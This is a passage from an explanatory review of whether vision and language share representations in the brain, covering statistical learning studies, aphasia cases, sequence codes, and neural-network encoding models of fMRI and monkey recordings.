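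Each infant then heard a single string repeated for as long as the infant looked at a blinking light. The 24 eight-month-olds listened for an average of 8.0 seconds to the words and 8.9 seconds to "nonwords", which put the same syllables in an order that never occurred in the stream. Infants often attend longer to something new, so these infants had evidently learned something about the order of the syllables.

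Another 24 infants took a harder test with "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another, as "kupado" does in the stream above. These infants had already heard the part-words, but still listened to them longer than to the words (7.6 seconds versus 6.8).

Infants could pass even the harder test without using transitional probabilities. "Bidaku" occurs about three times as often as "kupado", so they might just remember which strings were common. *Visual statistical learning in infancy* (Kirkham, Slemmer and Johnson, 2002) cites a 1998 follow-up experiment as evidence that infants do more than count strings.

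### The same probabilities in shapes

Kirkham, Slemmer and Johnson ran a visual version of the speech experiment with 48 infants, 16 each at two, five and eight months. The infants watched six coloured shapes appear one at a time, for a second each. The shapes came in three fixed pairs. For example, a blue cross might always follow a turquoise square. As in the speech experiment, the transitional probability was 1.0 within a pair and 0.33 between pairs.

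Once an infant's looking time had fallen by half, the experimenters alternated the familiar sequence with a random ordering of the same shapes. Most infants looked longer at the random one: 12 of the 16 two-month-olds, 11 of the five-month-olds and 12 of the eight-month-olds. The older infants did no better than the younger ones.

This test was easier than the one with part-words, because the random ordering included many transitions that the infants had never seen. They could also have responded to something simpler, such as how often the same pair came twice in a row. But Kirkham and colleagues describe another version in which the permitted and forbidden pairs occurred equally often, and eight-month-olds still told them apart.

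Vision also has patterns in space, which have no close equivalent in a stream of syllables. Fiser and Aslin (2001), in *Unsupervised Statistical Learning of Higher-Order Spatial Structures from Visual Scenes*, showed people displays of several shapes at once with no hint about what to look for. They learned where particular shapes tended to appear, how the two shapes in a pair were arranged wherever the pair appeared, and how well one shape predicted another.

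Monkeys can do some of this too, so sensitivity to transitional probabilities does not depend on having language. Kirkham and colleagues cite an experiment in which cotton-top tamarins passed the syllable test, including the part-words. *Auditory and Visual Sequence Learning in Humans and Monkeys* reports that humans and macaques respond more strongly to sequences with less predictable transitions, and in much the same way for sounds and pictures.

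In Marr's terms, these experiments support a shared function at the computational level, since infants pick up the same statistics from syllables and shapes. We can infer little from them about the algorithm, because Kirkham and colleagues had no evidence about how the infants computed the probabilities, and two separate mechanisms could have given the same results.

### One ability or two

If a single mechanism learns from both shapes and syllables, people who are good at learning from one should be good at learning from the other. *Statistical learning as an individual ability* (Siegelman and Frost, 2015) found almost no correlation between people's scores on the two tasks. Unreliable tests could also produce this result, but scores on each test were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.6 between two sittings. *Statistical Learning and Social Competency* also reports that visual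 and auditory scores were independent.

Frost, Armstrong and colleagues (2015), in *Domain generality versus modality specificity*, proposed that statistical learning is a set of general computational principles that different brain regions apply separately, each within its own limits. Auditory cortex, for example, is very sensitive to timing but less sensitive to spatial layout (*The Effects of Cognitive Fatigue and Articulatory Suppression on Statistical Language Learning*). Vision and hearing would then perform the same kind of computation in different brain regions, and one person could be good at visual statistical learning but poor at auditory statistical learning.

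Siegelman, Bogaerts and colleagues (2018) argued in *Linguistic entrenchment* that the syllables were responsible instead. Adults have heard their native language for decades, so some invented words will sound more natural to them than others, but they have no such expectations about abstract shapes. An earlier experiment supports this explanation. Erickson and colleagues gave people two syllable tests that differed only in their invented words, and the scores had a correlation of 0.17, which was not statistically significant. Both tests used speech, so differences between vision and hearing cannot explain the low correlation.

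To separate hearing from language, Siegelman, Bogaerts and colleagues replaced the syllables with everyday sounds, such as breaking glass and a barking dog. People recognise these sounds but have no expectations about which comes next. The researchers then measured each test's internal consistency, which is high if people who get one item right also tend to get the others right. A common standard is about 0.8.

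| Material | Internal consistency |
|---|---|
| Abstract shapes | 0.88 |
| Everyday sounds | 0.73 |
| Syllables | 0.42 |

People scored about equally well with syllables and everyday sounds, so difficulty does not explain the gap between the two. Playing the syllables for three times as long did not help. In a further experiment, the researchers traced differences among the invented words to how closely they resembled Hebrew, the participants' native language.

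Forty-two people took both the everyday-sound test and the shape test, and their scores had a correlation of 0.55. Imperfect tests make a correlation look weaker than it is. A standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, here 0.70 and 0.68:

$$\frac{0.55}{\sqrt{0.70\times0.68}}\approx 0.8$$

On this estimate, the two abilities share over 60% of their variation, which is good evidence that visual and auditory learning have something in common. Participants having a good or bad day cannot explain the correlation, because it was still 0.5 when the researchers used scores from a sound test taken about three months earlier. Lasting differences in attention or motivation might explain it, since the tests had the same format.

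The correlation also doesn't cover speech. The idea that the same ability works on syllables but is hidden by knowledge of Hebrew is inferred from the other experiments. Experience may also matter for writing. Some studies found that Mandarin speakers did better with visual than with auditory material, but *The Contributions of Statistical Learning to L2 Morphosyntax Processing* points out that studies of different language groups also used different tasks and materials.

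Even if language experience explains the zero correlation, separate evidence supports the limits that Frost and colleagues proposed. Infants can learn abstract rules from sequences of speech but fail when shapes appear one after another in the same pattern. Ferguson, Franconeri and Waxman (2018), in *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality*, arranged the shapes in space instead, and infants as young as three months learned the rule. They propose that hearing is best at extracting patterns over time, and vision across space.

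Electrical recordings from the scalp show a partial overlap between visual and auditory learning. According to *How individual differences shape ERP responses to visual statistical learning* (2025), both affect a response about 400 milliseconds after an item, which researchers associate with integrating the item into what came before. The visual effect appeared only in people who learned well. Learning from sounds also affects a response at about 100 milliseconds, but the visual task had no such early effect. The later stages may therefore have more in common than the earlier ones.

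Some children also learn in one modality but not the other. Pu and Zhao (2026), in *Auditory Statistical Learning Deficits in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, tested 30 autistic children aged seven to ten. As a group, they did better than chance on the visual task but not on the auditory one. This could be because the auditory learning mechanism failed, or because the children had difficulty processing the sounds before any learning began.

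Statistical learning may also explain less about language than the infant experiments suggest. In *Re‐Evaluating the Role of Statistical Learning*, Lukics, Dobó and colleagues (2026) tested learning, memory and language in 102 Hungarian children aged 8 to 15 and found that statistical learning was only modestly associated with the language scores. *Is there such a thing as a 'good statistical learner'?* (2021) reports little evidence that statistical learning is a single general ability.

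### Recognising a tone pattern by sight

Another approach is to teach people a pattern in one modality and test them in the other. Some earlier studies of this kind found a high level of transfer, while others found almost none. Durrant, Cairney and Lewis (2016), in *Cross-Modal Transfer of Statistical Information Benefits from Sleep*, suspected that many of these studies had tested people too soon.

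Their participants listened to 1,818 tones over almost seven minutes. The tones had seven pitches. After each pitch, one particular pitch came next 90% of the time, and the other six shared the remaining 10%. Later, the participants watched sequences in which a yellow circle jumped across a screen, taking one of seven heights at each step. In half of these sequences, the heights followed the same probabilities as the pitches. The participants had to say which sequences felt similar to the earlier tones, while random tones played in the background to stop them from imagining the circle's path as a tune.

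Eighteen people took the final tests after 30 minutes, and another 18 after 24 hours that included a night's sleep. Only the 24-hour group recognised the pattern by sight, and those who had more slow-wave sleep, the deepest kind, did better. The difference between the groups could be due to sleep or to the longer gap, but the link with slow-wave sleep suggests that sleep contributed.

This result supports a shared representation in a limited sense. The participants learned relations among pitches and could later apply them to heights. But pitch and height both run from low to high, so there was an obvious way to match them. There is no similarly obvious way to match "bidaku" to shapes, and the experiment did not involve speech.

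Other evidence suggests that at least some of this learning happens separately in vision and hearing. *Statistical learning across cognitive and affective domains* (2025), a review, reports that people can learn patterns in two modalities at once without interference. A single mechanism with limited capacity should show interference.

### Building structure in inferior frontal cortex

Transitional probabilities connect consecutive items, but sentences also have parts nested inside larger parts. In "John ate apples", "ate" combines with "apples", and the result combines with "John". Arithmetic expressions are nested in a similar way. Multiplication takes precedence over addition, so "3 × 4 + 8" is grouped as [[3 × 4] + 8], and "8 + 4 × 3" as [8 + [4 × 3]].

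Some researchers think one brain region builds such structures in every domain. The usual candidate is the left inferior frontal gyrus, a fold of the frontal lobe that contains Broca's area. Scans have often shown activity there during both language and arithmetic, but a single voxel can contain separate neurons for each task.

Nakai and Okanoya (2018), in *Neural Evidence of Cross-domain Structural Interaction between Language and Arithmetic*, tried to avoid this problem by using *repetition suppression*, the tendency of neurons to respond less when something repeats. If a region responds less to a sum after a sentence with the same grouping, some of the same neurons probably process both.

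The participants were 20 male Japanese students, chosen from the natural sciences because an earlier study had found larger effects in such students. In the sentence *tsuyoi kumaga nemuru*, "the strong bear sleeps", the first two words group together, like the first two numbers in "3 × 4 + 8". In *kumaga fukaku nemuru*, "the bear deeply sleeps", the last two words group together, like the last two numbers in "8 + 4 × 3". The students saw a sentence and then a sum, or the reverse, with each shown for two seconds. They judged whether the sentence was natural and whether the answer to the sum was a multiple of ten.

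The inferior frontal gyrus on both sides responded less when the groupings matched, whichever came first. When asked afterwards, none of the students had noticed the relation.

The evidence is fairly weak. The effect was not significant after correction for the number of brain locations tested, so the map of affected regions uses a more lenient threshold. In an analysis restricted to the inferior frontal gyrus, the effect was clearer on the left (p = 0.022) than on the right (p = 0.049). Matching structures also made no reliable difference to the students' speed or accuracy, although earlier behavioural studies had found one.

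Memory could also explain the result. In "8 + 4 × 3", a person has to remember the 8 while multiplying, and in "the bear deeply sleeps", they have to remember "the bear" until they reach its verb phrase. Nakai and Okanoya argue that matching and non-matching pairs contain the same items and so make the same overall demands on memory. But only the matching pairs make the same demand twice in a row, and that alone might reduce the response.

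### The language network's narrow range

Nakai and Okanoya cite several studies that found little or no response to arithmetic in language areas, including one by Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011). Like Wolna and colleagues, Fedorenko and colleagues locate the language network separately in each person, then measure how those areas respond to other tasks. The network's boundaries differ between people, so averaging over a fixed anatomical region can blend the responses of two neighbouring systems.

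Nakai and Okanoya averaged over such a region. They mainly targeted the rear part of the inferior frontal gyrus, which responded more to arithmetic than to sentences in their data, while an area further forward on the left responded more to sentences. *The language of geometry* also describes separate, neighbouring sectors of this cortex for linguistic and mathematical rules. The repetition effect may therefore be real but come from tissue outside the language network.

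If so, some frontal tissue still processes grouping in both language and arithmetic, while the language network deals mainly with language. The sums also appeared as printed symbols, and reading "3 × 4 + 8" has little in common with seeing a scene. Visual puzzles without symbols are more relevant to whether vision and language share these operations.

### Visual puzzles after the loss of language

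In 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described two people with severe aphasia after strokes, who had great difficulty understanding and producing language. *Separating logic and language*, from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, explains the two sets of puzzles the patients attempted. In one, they saw two lists of numbers and had to find the rule that turned one list into the other, such as reversing the order or removing every number above a certain size, and then apply it to new lists. In the other, called matrices, they saw a grid of geometric patterns with one missing and had to choose the pattern that completed it.

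The patients solved 76% and 98% of the number puzzles, about as well as healthy people, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. They also solved the vast majority of the matrices and scored well above the average for their age. MIT's McGovern Institute adds that they could communicate the number rules with gestures or sketches. They therefore probably understood the rules behind their correct answers.

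Brain scans of healthy adults fit these results. When people worked through logical deductions, their language areas responded no more than when they looked at a fixation point. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists calculation, music, navigation and understanding other people's thoughts among the abilities that often survive severe aphasia.

However, groups of people with aphasia often do badly on visual puzzles. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* describes results from Raven's Coloured Progressive Matrices, a standard test in which people complete a pattern. Some items require only visual matching, such as continuing a texture. Others require *relational reasoning*, working out how several features change across the grid. People with aphasia did especially badly on the relational items. In one study of 107 people with left-hemisphere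 strokes, those with aphasia had more trouble with these items than those without it, so brain damage in general does not explain the difference.

The group results and the two MIT patients are compatible. Larger strokes tend to damage both language areas and neighbouring areas, which can produce a correlation between aphasia and poor reasoning even if reasoning does not use the language network. Two people who reason normally despite severe aphasia are therefore stronger evidence than a group average about whether reasoning requires language. They are weaker evidence about whether language helps, because many people may talk themselves through a hard matrix problem and do worse when they no longer can.

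Both patients also had language before their strokes and may have used it to learn ways of reasoning. Their results are evidence about what an adult brain needs while solving a puzzle, but they do not show what a child needs to learn how to solve one.

A *dissociation* is a pattern in which one ability survives the loss of another. It can arise even when both abilities use the same system, if the surviving one needs less of it. That explanation is unlikely here, because damage severe enough to cause profound aphasia should have lowered the matrix scores at least a little. The puzzles and language more plausibly depend on different parts of the brain.

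Those parts could still share a function. The language network might combine words into phrases using much the same steps that another network uses to combine shapes into patterns. The MIT results neither support nor rule out this possibility.

### An inner code for geometric sequences

Work by Stanislas Dehaene's group suggests that such steps might be rotations, reflections and instructions to repeat something with a change. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* describes an experiment in which people saw a series of positions on a regular octagon. The researchers proposed that people store the series as a short program made of these steps.

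Suppose the corners are numbered 0 to 7. The program "move one step, and keep repeating" produces the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The less regular-looking sequence 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, 7 also has a short program: "jump to the opposite corner, and do this four times, starting one corner further round each time". This program has one instruction nested inside another, rather like a phrase inside a sentence. A random order has no short program, so a person has to store every position. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

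A learner could not find these patterns in a single pass from the transitional probabilities between corners, because each corner appears only once and so no transition repeats. The learner would have to notice relations between the moves instead.

Complexity predicted which sequences people treated as regular. This held for educated adults, young children and Amazonian adults without schooling, so people don't need formal geometry lessons to use something like the code. Complexity also predicted brain activity in several areas, including inferior frontal cortex just above Broca's area.

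The group then adapted the code to sequences of two sounds. For example, the sequence AABBAABB has the short program "two of each, then repeat". *Brain-imaging evidence for compression of binary sound sequences in human memory* reports that sequence complexity affected activity in each of the areas that the same participants used for mental arithmetic. These included the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, and parts of the frontal lobe that help plan movement. The paper describes similar findings for visual sequences, which activated mathematical areas but not language areas. In another experiment it cites, unexpected changes in both visual and auditory patterns affected mathematical areas but not language areas.

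These experiments give better evidence of sharing between vision and hearing than between vision and language. Sequences of positions and sequences of sounds activate some of the same brain areas, and versions of one code describe both. Effort could still explain the brain activity, since sequences with longer programs are harder to remember, and parietal and frontal areas like these respond to difficulty in many tasks. Effort explains the behaviour less convincingly, because the code predicts *which* sequences people will find hard.

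Dehaene's group concludes that the brain has "multiple internal languages" for different kinds of content, and suggests that the ability to encode nested sequences may be common to language, mathematics and music. If so, vision and language could share the operation of putting one structure inside another, but apply it in different parts of the brain and to different basic elements, such as rotations and reflections in the octagon code and categories such as nouns and verbs in grammar. The experiments on positions and sounds have not tested the link to grammar, because none used the same measure of complexity to predict responses to sentences.

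## Brain responses to films, stories and captions

A film of a dog chasing a cat and a spoken description of the chase have no sights or sounds in common, but they have much the same meaning. Some parts of the brain may respond to that meaning in either form. To test this, researchers need a single measure that applies to both films and speech. Artificial networks can provide one because they turn both film frames and sentences into lists of numbers.

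### How an encoding model works

An *encoding model* predicts a brain response from features, which are numbers that describe what the person saw or heard. A simple set of features for a film clip might have one number for how much of it shows people and another for how much shows buildings. Most current studies instead use the activations of an artificial network, which gives hundreds of numbers per clip.

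The next step is to fit a regression for each voxel. The regression looks for the weight on each feature that best reproduces the voxel's signal:

$$\hat{w}=\underset{w}{\arg\min}\ \sum_t (y_t-x_t\cdot w)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the voxel's signal at time $t$, $x_t$ is the list of features and $w$ is the list of weights. The sum measures the prediction error. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the voxel's fitted weights are 0.8 for people and −0.2 for buildings. If a clip scores 1 for people and 0.5 for buildings, the predicted signal is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.7.

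The researchers then use the weights to predict responses to new stimuli, and correlate the predictions with the measured signal. A high correlation means that a weighted sum of the features can extract information that the voxel's signal follows. The brain may still compute that information in a completely different way from the network.

### From stories to films and back

Researchers can also test whether encoding models transfer between modalities. *Brain encoding models based on multimodal transformers* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2023) tested this with brain recordings from five people. The participants had listened with their eyes closed to ten spoken stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, just over two hours in total, and had watched two hours of silent video made of 10- to 20-second clips.

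The features came from BridgeTower, a transformer trained on pictures with captions. The researchers gave it the stories without pictures and the film frames without text. They represented each word with 768 numbers, calculated with 20 words of context on either side, and averaged the features of the 30 frames in each two-second stretch of film. Because the fMRI signal lags behind brain activity, the regression used the features from two, four, six and eight seconds earlier. Each voxel therefore had 3,072 weights to fit from only about 3,600 measurements per experiment, so the penalty on large weights was important.

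BridgeTower processes words and images with different matrices, so its text and image features can represent the same content in different coordinates. To correct for this, the researchers fit linear maps between the two kinds of features using a separate set of captioned photographs.

The models fitted on stories predicted responses to films in many parietal, temporal and frontal regions. Outside visual cortex, they often did nearly as well as models fitted on films. Models fitted on films also predicted responses to stories in many of the same regions, but much less accurately. This may be because the stories included abstract content such as emotions, which the silent clips rarely showed, and developed over minutes instead of seconds.

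In visual cortex, the transfer scores were negative, meaning that the signal tended to fall when the model predicted a rise. For example, a voxel might respond more to people than to places in a film, but do the opposite in a story. Tang and colleagues used some of the scans to find voxels with such reversals, switched the sign of their weights, and tested the corrected models on other scans. The average correlation across the whole cortex rose from 0.005 to 0.023 for models transferred from stories to films, and from 0.003 to 0.010 for those transferred from films to stories.

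The reversal therefore seems fairly systematic, but its cause is unknown. If every voxel in a region reversed its preferences, the region would still have a shared representation in the sense used here, because changing the sign of every number doesn't change the lengths of vectors or the angles between them.

The averages are tiny partly because they include large areas of cortex that process neither stories nor films. The participants also heard or saw each item only once, so the data were noisy. The averages are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor measure of how much is shared in any one region.

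To find out what kind of content transferred, Tang and colleagues looked for the main dimensions along which the story weights varied between voxels. The largest dimension separated people and social interactions from places and objects. The story and film weights agreed on this dimension and two others of the top ten in voxels that responded predictably to both stories and films, but on none in voxels that responded predictably to only one. This is good evidence of a shared representation, but mostly of broad categories. A voxel may also contain separate neurons for stories and films, although some single neurons respond to both a person's picture and their name.

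Training on pictures and text together made little difference to transfer. The researchers repeated the analysis with one network trained only on text and another trained only on images, again joined by linear maps. Transfer from stories to films fell only from 0.0230 to 0.0219, and transfer from films to stories fell from 0.0097 to 0.0074. However, fitting the linear maps required captioned photographs, which is itself a form of joint training. A version of BridgeTower with random weights did much worse, so the linear maps alone cannot explain the transfer.

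### Matching maps at the border of visual cortex

The recordings came from earlier work that compared where the brain represents things people see and things they hear about. Popham (2021), in *Investigating Relationships Between Semantic Representations in the Human Brain*, fitted one set of encoding models to silent films and another to stories, then compared the maps along the front edge of visual cortex. Wherever a patch just behind this border responded to a category in films, a patch just in front of it responded to the same category in stories.

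The team first noticed the pattern for places. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Map of Meaning in the Brain Changes Ideas About Memory*, the response changed gradually from pictures of places to words about places over a couple of centimetres of cortex, with both represented in between. Popham then developed a statistical method to search for similar transitions along the whole border and found them for all of the hundreds of categories in the experiments. The Gallant Lab's *Visual and linguistic semantic representations are aligned at the border* (2021) describes the two maps as joining smoothly into one.

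Tang and colleagues found transfer when they tested whether the same voxel has similar preferences for stories and films, whereas Popham found similar preferences in neighbouring patches. The matching order of these patches suggests that the two maps are organised in a similar way, although the patches themselves are not shared. The two studies used some of the same recordings, so they are not independent evidence.

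Popham suggests that visual areas pass information about each category through a separate channel to the matching language patch. Short connections between neighbouring patches would do this efficiently. But the maps show only which patches prefer the same categories. Other experiments would have to test whether signals pass between the patches, and in which direction.

### Understanding descriptions of motion

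Motion is a useful test case because scientists know which brain areas process visual motion. Dravida, Saxe and Bedny (2013), in *People can understand descriptions of motion without activating visual motion brain regions*, located these areas in each of 18 people by showing them moving and stationary dots, including dots that traced the movements of a person walking. They identified eight regions, four in each hemisphere, including V5/MT.

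The same people also did two language tasks. In one, they heard pairs of words and judged how similar their meanings were. Some words suggested a lot of motion, like "to roll", and others suggested little, like "to smell". In the other, they read passages of four short sentences and judged how plausible each sentence was. The passages were about either physical actions, such as kicking a stool, or mental events, such as admiring something.

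None of the eight regions responded more to the motion words than to the other words. Only one, in the right parietal lobe, responded more to the motion passages, and the difference was just 0.02 percentage points of signal (p = 0.03). The researchers did not correct this result for testing several regions. Eight independent tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive.

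The participants understood what they read, since they rated impossible sentences as much less plausible than the rest. Understanding motion verbs such as "to roll" therefore does not seem to require activity in the areas that respond to visual motion. An area in the left temporal lobe did respond more to motion verbs than to the names of animals and plants, but it did not respond to visual motion. It also responded about equally to verbs that suggest a lot of motion and verbs that suggest little, so it probably processes something about verbs or their meanings more generally.

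Other studies have found that V5/MT responds to sentences about motion. Dravida and colleagues think the difference depends on how vividly people imagine the scene. Their passages jumped between unrelated events, while some of the other studies used longer, more coherent stories. In another study, V5/MT responded to sentences about something moving towards the reader, but not to sentences about it moving away.

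The method of analysis may also matter. Dravida and colleagues compared each region's average response, while Urbaniak and colleagues looked for differences in the pattern of responses across voxels, which can exist even when the average is the same. This may be why Urbaniak and colleagues found a weak trace of word meaning in V5/MT.

Recent learning can also make visual areas respond to words. In *Semantic Grounding of Novel Spoken Words in the Primary Visual Cortex*, people heard invented words while seeing pictures, such as one word with four different cats. Later, hearing these words alone activated primary visual cortex. Words that had been paired with a wide range of unrelated objects produced no significant response there. However, people can also understand words without a detectable response in visual areas.

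### Captions that predict responses to pictures

Researchers can also predict how the brain responds to a picture from a written description of it. In *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025) used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI recordings from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. Each photograph had captions from five other people. The researchers fed the captions to MPNet, a language model, and averaged the five resulting vectors, or *embeddings*, for each photograph. They used these averages as the features of an encoding model.

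The model predicted responses across much of the higher visual cortex. Its accuracy came close to the agreement between one participant's responses and the average of the others. It also worked for new sentences that didn't describe any picture in the experiment. It predicted the highest activity in areas known to respond to faces and bodies when the sentences were about people, and in areas that respond to places when they were about landscapes.

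The researchers also ran the process in reverse, predicting a caption embedding from a person's brain activity and then searching 3.1 million captions for the closest match. The captions they found often described the photograph well.

An encoding model can scale or ignore features to fit each voxel, so it can predict brain responses well even if the brain and the language model differ in which scenes they represent as similar. *Representational similarity analysis* compares the two sets of similarities without fitting weights. For every pair of scenes, researchers calculate how different the two brain patterns are, usually as one minus their correlation. They do the same for the two caption embeddings, then correlate the two lists of differences.

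For example, suppose that the differences between three scenes are as follows:

| Pair of scenes | Difference in brain patterns | Difference in caption embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Two beaches | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First beach and kitchen | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Second beach and kitchen | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The numbers differ between the two systems, but their order is the same, so the same scenes are most alike in both. Doerig and colleagues found this kind of agreement in much the same visual areas as with the encoding model.

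They also tested which parts of the captions mattered. Embeddings of whole captions matched the brain better than lists of the objects in the picture, the caption's verbs alone, or the average of separate embeddings for each word. Nouns alone also did worse everywhere except in early visual cortex. The match therefore depends on how the words combine, but apparently not on grammar. When the researchers scrambled the word order, the new embeddings correlated at 0.91 with the originals and matched the brain about as well. MPNet may have captured the meaning of simple captions from the words alone, since there are few sensible ways to combine "car", "dirt", "road" and "driving".

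MPNet was trained only on text, but that text included captions from the collection that supplied the photographs. Its developers had fine-tuned it to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same scene. This should make it better at capturing what several people notice in a photograph, and so may have improved its match with visual cortex, although other language models did about equally well.

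Doerig and colleagues also trained image networks to produce the embedding of each photograph's caption. These networks matched higher visual areas better than otherwise identical networks trained to name the objects. They also matched the brain better than the caption embeddings did, probably because they kept some visual information that the captions left out, such as the positions of objects.

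The participants' task in the scanner was to say whether they had seen each photograph before, and some may have silently described the photographs to themselves to help them remember. If so, some of the match would come from those descriptions rather than from vision.

### Arranging pictures and sentences by similarity

Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, tested whether people's judgements show the same agreement. Sixty-three people arranged 100 photographs inside a circle on a screen, placing similar ones close together. In another session at least a week earlier or later, they did the same with 100 captions of those photographs. The distances gave an estimate of how different each of the 4,950 pairs seemed.

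When the researchers averaged judgements across all participants, the distances between pictures and the distances between captions correlated at 0.78. Between individuals, the average correlation was only 0.16. Averaging removes both random error and personal differences, so the higher figure measures what the group has in common and greatly overstates how closely any two people agree.

The choice of photographs may also have raised the correlation, because the 100 scenes came from a set selected to cover as wide a range of caption meanings as possible. It is easier to agree that a pizza differs from a ski slope than to rank ten ski slopes by similarity, so a set of closely related scenes would be a harder test.

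Judgements of the pictures and judgements of their captions both predicted brain responses to the photographs in the eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. The correlations were highest in the same visual regions, peaking at 0.36 for pictures and 0.35 for captions. Judgements of captions still predicted the responses when the researchers used only those from people who had not yet seen the pictures, so memory of the pictures cannot explain the result.

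People may have used visual imagery to make these judgements. A person who reads "a man surfs a large wave" may picture the scene and compare it with other imagined scenes. Simkova and colleagues point out that MPNet's embeddings showed a similar arrangement, although MPNet has no visual experience. This shows that people could have made the judgements without imagery, but not that they did.

The shared representation in these experiments comes partly from the materials, because each caption describes its photograph. The agreement is still informative, because people and brain areas grouped the photographs largely by what captions describe, when they could have grouped them by colour, layout or viewpoint, which captions rarely mention.

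### A comparison with monkeys

There are two main explanations for why language models predict activity in visual cortex. One is that learning a language changes how people see. The other is that visual cortex and language reflect the same regularities in the world, such as boats being near water and plates being near food. *Linguistics and human brain*, a 2026 review, describes the influence of language on perception as a long-standing dispute. Many of the reported effects are small, some may not replicate, and it is often unclear whether language affects perception itself or only later decisions and memory.

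If language is responsible for the match, captions should not predict visual responses in animals that have no language. Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, using responses from six macaques and four Natural Scenes Dataset participants to the same 1,000 photographs. The human data came from fMRI and the monkey data from electrodes in visual cortex. The researchers fitted encoding models using networks trained on images alone, on text alone, or on images together with text. The text networks received only the captions.

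| Region | Image networks | Text networks | Image-and-text networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human higher visual cortex | 0.365 | 0.332 | 0.365 |
| Macaque higher visual cortex | 0.441 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Human early visual cortex | 0.335 | 0.178 | 0.333 |
| Macaque early visual cortex (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.107 | 0.348 |

The text networks predicted responses in higher visual cortex about equally well in humans and macaques. They did much worse in early visual cortex, which responds to details that captions leave out, so their success in higher visual cortex was not simply due to being flexible enough to fit any data. The text networks that worked best for humans also tended to work best for macaques.

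This makes sense if the captions name things that visual cortex distinguishes anyway. A group of neurons in a monkey may respond strongly to faces. Captions that mention a man or a woman usually go with photographs that contain a face, so a text network can predict when those neurons will respond, even if the monkey knows no words.

Conwell and colleagues then predicted the human responses from the monkey responses, the best image network and the best text network. They compared every combination of these three to work out how much each source explained alone and how much the sources explained in common.

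| Source of the explained variance in human higher visual cortex | Share |
|---|---|
| Monkeys, image network and text network | 46.6% |
| Monkeys and text network | 12.1% |
| Monkeys and image network | 8.3% |
| Image network only | 18.4% |
| Text network only | 14.6% |

The monkey responses accounted for 67% of the variance that the three sources explained together, and about 80% of the variance that the text network explained. This is strong evidence that most of the match between captions and human visual cortex does not depend on having language.

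The 14.6% that only the text network explained might reflect an effect of language on human vision, but it could have other causes. The image network alone explained slightly more, which is unlikely to be due to language. The monkeys had seen far less varied scenes than the people had. They also saw each photograph for only 150 milliseconds, and the main analysis used their responses from the first 150 milliseconds, whereas fMRI combines activity over several seconds.

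The text network's unique contribution was greatest towards the front and sides of human visual cortex, including an area that responds to bodies. Conwell and colleagues note that this area may represent how people and objects relate in a scene. They also cite evidence that language models predict visual cortex responses less well for moving events or abstract properties of images, so the results for photographs may not apply to everything people see.

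### Damage to connections with language areas

Studies of people with brain damage test more directly whether the language system affects human visual cortex. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, studied 33 people whose strokes had largely spared the visual areas of interest but damaged other regions and connections to varying degrees. In the scanner, the patients saw grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each one is normally red. The researchers measured how closely the similarity between activity patterns in colour-sensitive visual cortex matched the similarity between the objects' real colours. If a region represents colour knowledge, its patterns for a grey banana and a grey lemon should be alike.

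The researchers also measured the condition of the nerve fibres between this visual region and six language areas, using a scan that detects how much more easily water moves along intact fibres than across them. Patients with more damage to the fibres leading to the left anterior temporal lobe had weaker colour patterns in visual cortex, with a correlation of 0.56. This relation remained after the researchers accounted for the total amount of damage and the condition of an earlier visual pathway. The matching connection on the right side showed no such relation (−0.01).

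Damage to the same connection was also associated with worse knowledge of object colours (correlation 0.46). But the strength of the colour patterns in visual cortex did not reliably predict this knowledge (correlation 0.11). The connection may therefore help people know that bananas are yellow without relying on these patterns.

The upper part of the anterior temporal lobe is a plausible source of knowledge from language. Liu and colleagues describe evidence that it represents the colours of objects even in people born blind, who can only have learned those colours from other people. The task involved the word "red", but all the patients who took a separate colour-matching test could match it to the right colour.

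Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models*, asked whether language affects how visual cortex represents objects. They compared three image networks of the same design. CLIP learned from images with captions, ResNet from images with category labels, and MoCo from images alone. In four sets of fMRI recordings, CLIP matched parts of visual cortex in ways the other two did not. One set came from deaf people who used sign language, and their results were similar to those of hearing people.

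In stroke patients with more damage to the connection between left visual cortex and the left angular gyrus, a language area in the parietal lobe, CLIP's specific match was weaker and MoCo's was stronger. One interpretation is that visual cortex relies more on purely visual information when it receives less input from language areas. Damage to the equivalent connection on the right showed neither effect.

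This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. Chen and colleagues tested connections to six language areas, and only the one to the angular gyrus was significant (p = 0.02). They did not correct for the number of tests, and a simple correction would require a p-value below about 0.008. A separate search through all the brain's white matter did include a correction and also found effects near this connection.

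CLIP had also learned from a much larger and more varied set of images than the other networks. When the researchers compared versions of CLIP and an image-only network trained on the same images, CLIP's specific match disappeared in two of the four sets of recordings. The relation with damage to the left connection remained, with a correlation of 0.34, but the correlation for the right connection was now 0.18, so the difference between the two sides was less clear.

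The two lesion studies almost certainly used the same patients, so neither replicates the other. The number of patients, their ages and sexes, and the hospital all match, and Chen and colleagues took their data from a project on colour. The studies also differ on which connections matter. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect for the anterior temporal lobe, which was the most important area in Liu and colleagues' analysis. This might be because one study measured colour knowledge and the other a more general match with CLIP, or it could be chance.

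### How both explanations could be true

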